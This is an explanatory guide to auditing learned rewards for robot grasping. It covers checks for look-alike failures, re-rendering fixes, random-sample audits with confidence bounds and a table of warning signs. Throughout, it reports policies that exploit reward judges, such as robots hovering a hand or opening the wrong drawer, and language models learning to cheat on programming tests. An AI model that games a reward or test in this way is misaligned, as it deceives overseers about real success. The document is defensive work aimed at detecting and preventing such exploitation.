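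The last step requires some knowledge of the policy. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other attempt, so it should be compared with the average of all attempts. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and leave another cube alone. The starting policy chose a cube largely by its position, so a stack with the wrong cube mainly replaced a stack with the right one and should be compared with successful stacks.

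With the correct cube in the first position and a similar red cube in the second, wrong stacks scored an average of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The check predicted more wrong stacks, and training raised them from 20 to 69 per cent. After the cubes swapped places, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and correct ones 0.73, and training eliminated wrong stacks. The comparison used for the drawer task would have predicted an increase instead, because 0.52 was still above the average of all attempts, 0.34.

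The check was correct in all nine studies that Luo and colleagues ran with full training, rejecting the reward in five and accepting it in four. They made seven of the nine predictions before training. The studies are not fully independent, since five use the drawer task and four of those share a starting policy. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

A mean score can also hide a few dangerous attempts, as Shapira and colleagues point out in their analysis of chatbots. Suppose nine out of ten look-alike failures score 0 and the tenth scores 1, while every other attempt scores 0.2. The look-alikes' mean is 0.1, so they pass the check. With β = 1, their average weight is 1.17, against 1.22 for the rest, and they become slightly rarer. But with β = 0.2, the averages are 15.7 and 2.7, and the look-alikes become more common. The highest-scoring failures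 are therefore worth examining as well as the mean.

### Changing the picture the reward model receives

When the check rejects a reward, training more gently only slows the growth in failures. In the drawer task, the policy opened the wrong drawer more and more often as it moved away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues instead changed the pictures that Robometer scored. After each attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its original position in a copy of the simulation and rendered the pictures again. If the robot had wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new pictures showed it closed.

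The repair reduced the mean score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19. This was below the new overall average of 0.27, so the repaired reward passed the check. Training on it raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about as much as training on the true outcome did. In the stacking arrangement where the original reward had failed, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and no wrong stacks remained.

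Two comparisons show that the improvement came from returning the objects to their places. Rendering the pictures again without moving anything did not fix the problem. On the drawer task, giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre worked worse than the original reward. Successes fell from the starting policy's 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts, because 85 of those 88 had also nudged another drawer.

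Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects. A team with such a simulator can often calculate the true outcome and use that as the reward, so re-rendering is most useful where success is hard to define in code but the objects that should stay put are obvious.

It also wouldn't stop a hand from hovering in front of the object it was told to grasp, because that object hasn't moved and there is nothing to put back. The equivalent repair would be to render the attempt from the side, which would show the gap between hand and object. Luo and colleagues didn't test this.

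Their evidence for the check has similar limits. It covers two simulated tasks, one of which they repeated on a physical arm, and the judges were models. The failures involved the wrong object, a mistake that a person watching the recording would usually notice. A missed grasp may be invisible in the recording, so applying the check to human judgments of grasps is a reasonable but untested extension.

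### Adapting the check to human judgments of grasps

For grasps, the main change is in the labelling. Luo and colleagues suggest that a person can label the attempts from video when there is no simulator. But someone watching from the raters' camera may mistake the same hovering hands for grasps, and the check will then miss the raters' errors. The labels need to come from the simulator's record or from a physical measurement, such as a side camera combined with a force reading.

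The team would run the starting policy several hundred times and use the measurement to sort the attempts into actual successes, look-alike failures and other failures. A failure should count as a look-alike if the object appears to be between the fingers in the raters' view, whether or not any rater accepts it. If look-alikes were defined as the failures that fooled raters, they would score highly by definition, making the check circular.

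Raters then judge the recordings without knowing the measurements. If the team will train on a reward model fitted to such judgments, it should also use that model to score attempts the model hasn't learned from. The table shows an invented result for pass-or-fail judgments, where the mean score is the share of attempts that raters pass.

| Outcome | Attempts | Judged successful | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
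| Actual success | 30 | 27 | 0.90 |
| Look-alike failure | 15 | 9 | 0.60 |
| Other failure | 255 | 5 | 0.02 |
| All | 300 | 41 | 0.14 |

The raters judge 283 of the 300 attempts (94 per cent) correctly, and they pass real grasps more often than look-alikes. The reward still fails the check, because look-alikes average 0.60, far above the overall average of 0.14. When most attempts are plain failures, the overall average is low, so even a modest score for look-alikes can exceed it.

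Suppose that with a second camera raters pass only one of the 15 look-alikes. The look-alikes' mean score falls to 0.07, just below the new overall average of 0.11. But with only 15 look-alikes, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 30 per cent, so the team can't yet conclude that the reward is safe. The team can stage more look-alikes to get a better estimate, because the check depends on how highly they score, not on how often the starting policy produces them.

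Staging also helps when the starting policy produces no look-alikes, since it may still learn to produce them during training, as research on language models that write code suggests. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs in which the models could cheat on programming tests. A model that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its answers were cheats, and one that rarely cheated could discover the trick and quickly come to rely on it. The learning rate, the order of the tasks and the number of answers per task all affected the timing.

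An error in the reward does harm only if the policy can learn to exploit it during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers for language models, describes a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing a particular word. When that word was "python", training reduced the share of correct answers from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. An error that occurred only half the time did not cause this damage, because the policy gained too little from it. A team that stages failures that look like successes should therefore start with those that require the least skill, such as a hovering hand.

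### Checks during training

In a simulator, a program can record the true outcome of every attempt without passing it to the reward. On a physical robot, measuring every attempt may take too long, so the team needs to measure a sample at regular points in training. Fixed intervals work here, as they did for the user's labels in the experiments by Singh and colleagues. To estimate the error rate, though, the team needs to choose attempts at random rather than pick the highest-scoring ones.

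Suppose the team tests 30 randomly chosen judged successes at each point and pauses training if five or more are false. If 5 per cent of judged successes are false, the chance of an unnecessary pause is less than 2 per cent. If the share has risen to 30 per cent, the chance of a pause is 97 per cent. The team should choose the limit before it sees any results, because it may be tempted to explain away a fifth false success once the robot seems to be improving.

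A sample of this size detects a sudden change but not a slow one. When Luo and colleagues trained a second starting policy on Robometer, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7 percentage points after a quarter of the training, 2.0 after half and 3.8 at the end. Thirty tests at each point would almost certainly have missed this. Pooling successive samples helps, but the policy changes between them, so the pooled result doesn't describe any single policy, and the final policy needs a larger audit of its own.

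### An audit of 100 judged successes

After training, the team physically tests 100 judged successes. If it finds no false successes, the share of judged successes that are false could still be above zero. If that share is *f*, the chance of finding none in 100 independent tests is (1 − *f*)^100. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *f* is 0.0295, so the 95 per cent upper bound on *f* is about 3 per cent. When no false successes are found, dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this bound.

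If 12 of the 100 are false, the best estimate is 12 per cent. The Wilson interval, which *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) uses for its robot trials, gives a range around it. For an observed share *p* in *n* tests, with *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the interval is

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²).

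With *p* = 0.12 and *n* = 100, the centre is 0.134 and the half-width 0.064, so the range is from 7 to 20 per cent. That is narrow enough to show that the judge has a problem, but too wide to show whether a small change to the camera has helped. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, also gives a figure of about 100 real attempts for estimating a single rate, because the margin of error is then at most ten points either way.

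**The sample must be random.** Suppose 900 of 1,000 judged successes look clear and 2 per cent of them are false, while 100 look doubtful and 60 per cent of those are false. Overall, 7.8 per cent of the judged successes are false. An operator who tests only the doubtful ones will estimate 60 per cent, and one who picks good examples for a demonstration will estimate 2 per cent. Testing doubtful or high-scoring attempts is a good way to find errors, but the results should not be included in the estimate.

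On a physical robot, the team usually has to choose which attempts to test before they happen, because a grasp can't be tested once the hand has opened. A computer can pick them at random. In each chosen attempt, the robot finishes the normal recording, then releases the object over a scale while a side camera films the whole attempt. Raters see only the normal recording. If they pass 80 per cent of attempts, about 125 tests will include 100 judged successes.

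The attempts should also span the objects, positions and days that the result is meant to cover. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator. If the 100 tests come from ten sessions of ten, and outcomes within a session have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 53 independent tests. Finding no false successes would then give an upper bound of about 5.5 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

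**The sample must come from the current policy.** In the earlier example of 100 attempts before and after training, 13 per cent of the first policy's judged successes were false, compared with 38 per cent of the trained policy's, so an audit of the first policy would have understated the trained policy's rate. Any further training, even to correct a fault found in the audit, requires a new sample.

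**The measurement must be one that the reward never used.** If the reward includes the gripper's force reading, training may have taught the robot to press its fingers against each other or against the edge of the bin. Checking against the same reading would then confirm these false successes. Attempts that the team used to correct the reward are also unsuitable for the check, so the team can divide the tests into two groups, one for improving the reward and one only for reporting results.

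The measurement also has to be able to detect the failure. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, a small simulated study, a program that checked for false successes using the robot's joint speeds caught 97 per cent of them when the task was to transfer a cube, but only 65 per cent when it was to insert a peg. A program that used a camera image caught 94 per cent of the peg failures. The study describes the joint-speed figures as optimistic because the simulated sensors had no noise. If an audit's measurement catches only 65 per cent of false successes, finding 12 suggests that there were about 18, and finding none puts the upper bound at 4.5 per cent.

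### Why judged failures need testing too

An audit of only the judged successes can't find real grasps that raters judged to be failures. Suppose raters pass 800 of 1,000 attempts. In random samples of 100 from each group, 12 judged successes turn out to be false and 10 judged failures turn out to be real grasps. Scaled up to all 1,000 attempts, that gives an estimated 96 false successes and 20 missed ones.

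| | Judged successful | Judged failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 704 | 20 | 724 |
| Actual failure | 96 | 180 | 276 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The estimated success rate is 72 per cent, compared with the 80 per cent that the raters reported. The table also shows that raters passed 96 of 276 actual failures, or 35 per cent. That figure is more informative about the judge than the 12 per cent, but the team can calculate it only if it has also tested judged failures.

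Successful grasps that raters judge as failures also matter, because training can steer the robot away from good grasps that raters can't see clearly. An audit of only the judged successes would miss these attempts.

Physical tests are expensive, but cheaper evidence can supplement them. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and get a valid confidence interval, provided the real trials are a random sample. The saving in real trials may be small. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that one such method saved up to a quarter of them when simulated and real results agreed closely, and none when the results were nearly unrelated.

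Comparing two policies takes more tests than auditing one. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts at a pancake task and another in 11 of 17. The rates are 83 and 65 per cent, yet there is about an 11 per cent probability that the second policy is better. According to *Physical AI*, a team needs about 356 independent attempts per policy to reliably distinguish success rates of 60 and 70 per cent. A claim that a new visual aid improved grasping by a few percentage points therefore needs several hundred physical outcomes to support it.

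### Warning signs and how to respond

Some problems are visible before a full audit. The table lists the main signs for a grasping robot.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise while measured success stalls or falls | Training is exploiting the reward | Stop, return to the last policy that passed an audit and correct the reward |
| Measured success rises, but judged success rises faster | Real grasps and look-alikes are growing together | Sort the failures by type and repeat the pre-training check on the current policy |
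| The highest-scoring attempts share an odd position of the hand | The policy has found a position that looks good on camera | Test the top 20 physically and view them from the side |
| Raters pass far fewer attempts when they also see a second camera | The usual view hides failures | Add the camera, collect new judgments and audit with a different measurement |
| Raters answer "can't tell" more often | The hand is hiding the contact | Move the camera or use an instrument reading |
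| Physical tests find more missed successes | Raters are too strict or don't recognise a new kind of grasp | Clarify the definition and relabel those attempts |

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, give a clear example of the first sign. They trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, using a vision-language model's judgments of success as the reward. The model often classed an attempt as successful when the robot had only picked the nut up. Over five runs, the reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

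Gumbsch and colleagues improved the judge's instruction before training. They cut a few successful demonstrations into clips that ended at different moments, and a person marked when the task was complete. A second model then proposed new wordings, and the software kept those that produced fewer errors, giving false successes 100 times the weight of missed ones. Policies trained with the new instructions did better in several simulated tasks. But the failure clips only showed successful attempts cut off before completion, so a robot team would have to add recordings of hovering hands and slipping objects to make the method useful for grasps. Weighting false successes so heavily can also lead the search to an instruction that makes the judge reject everything, so the researchers repeated the search from different starting points.

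The second sign is easier to overlook because the robot really is improving, as it was in the drawer task. Only a separate count of each kind of failure would have exposed the problem there. In the same research, a study that began from a different starting policy showed the third sign. Of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest, 13 were wrong-drawer failures, so checking just those 16 recordings against the simulator's record would have revealed the fault.

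Once a policy has learned to exploit the reward, another policy trained on its attempts can learn to do the same. *Checking the Checkers* describes six language models trained on examples of which only 1.2 per cent contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of further training, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Robots may behave differently, but this result is a good reason to test a policy's apparent successes physically before using them as demonstrations for the next policy.
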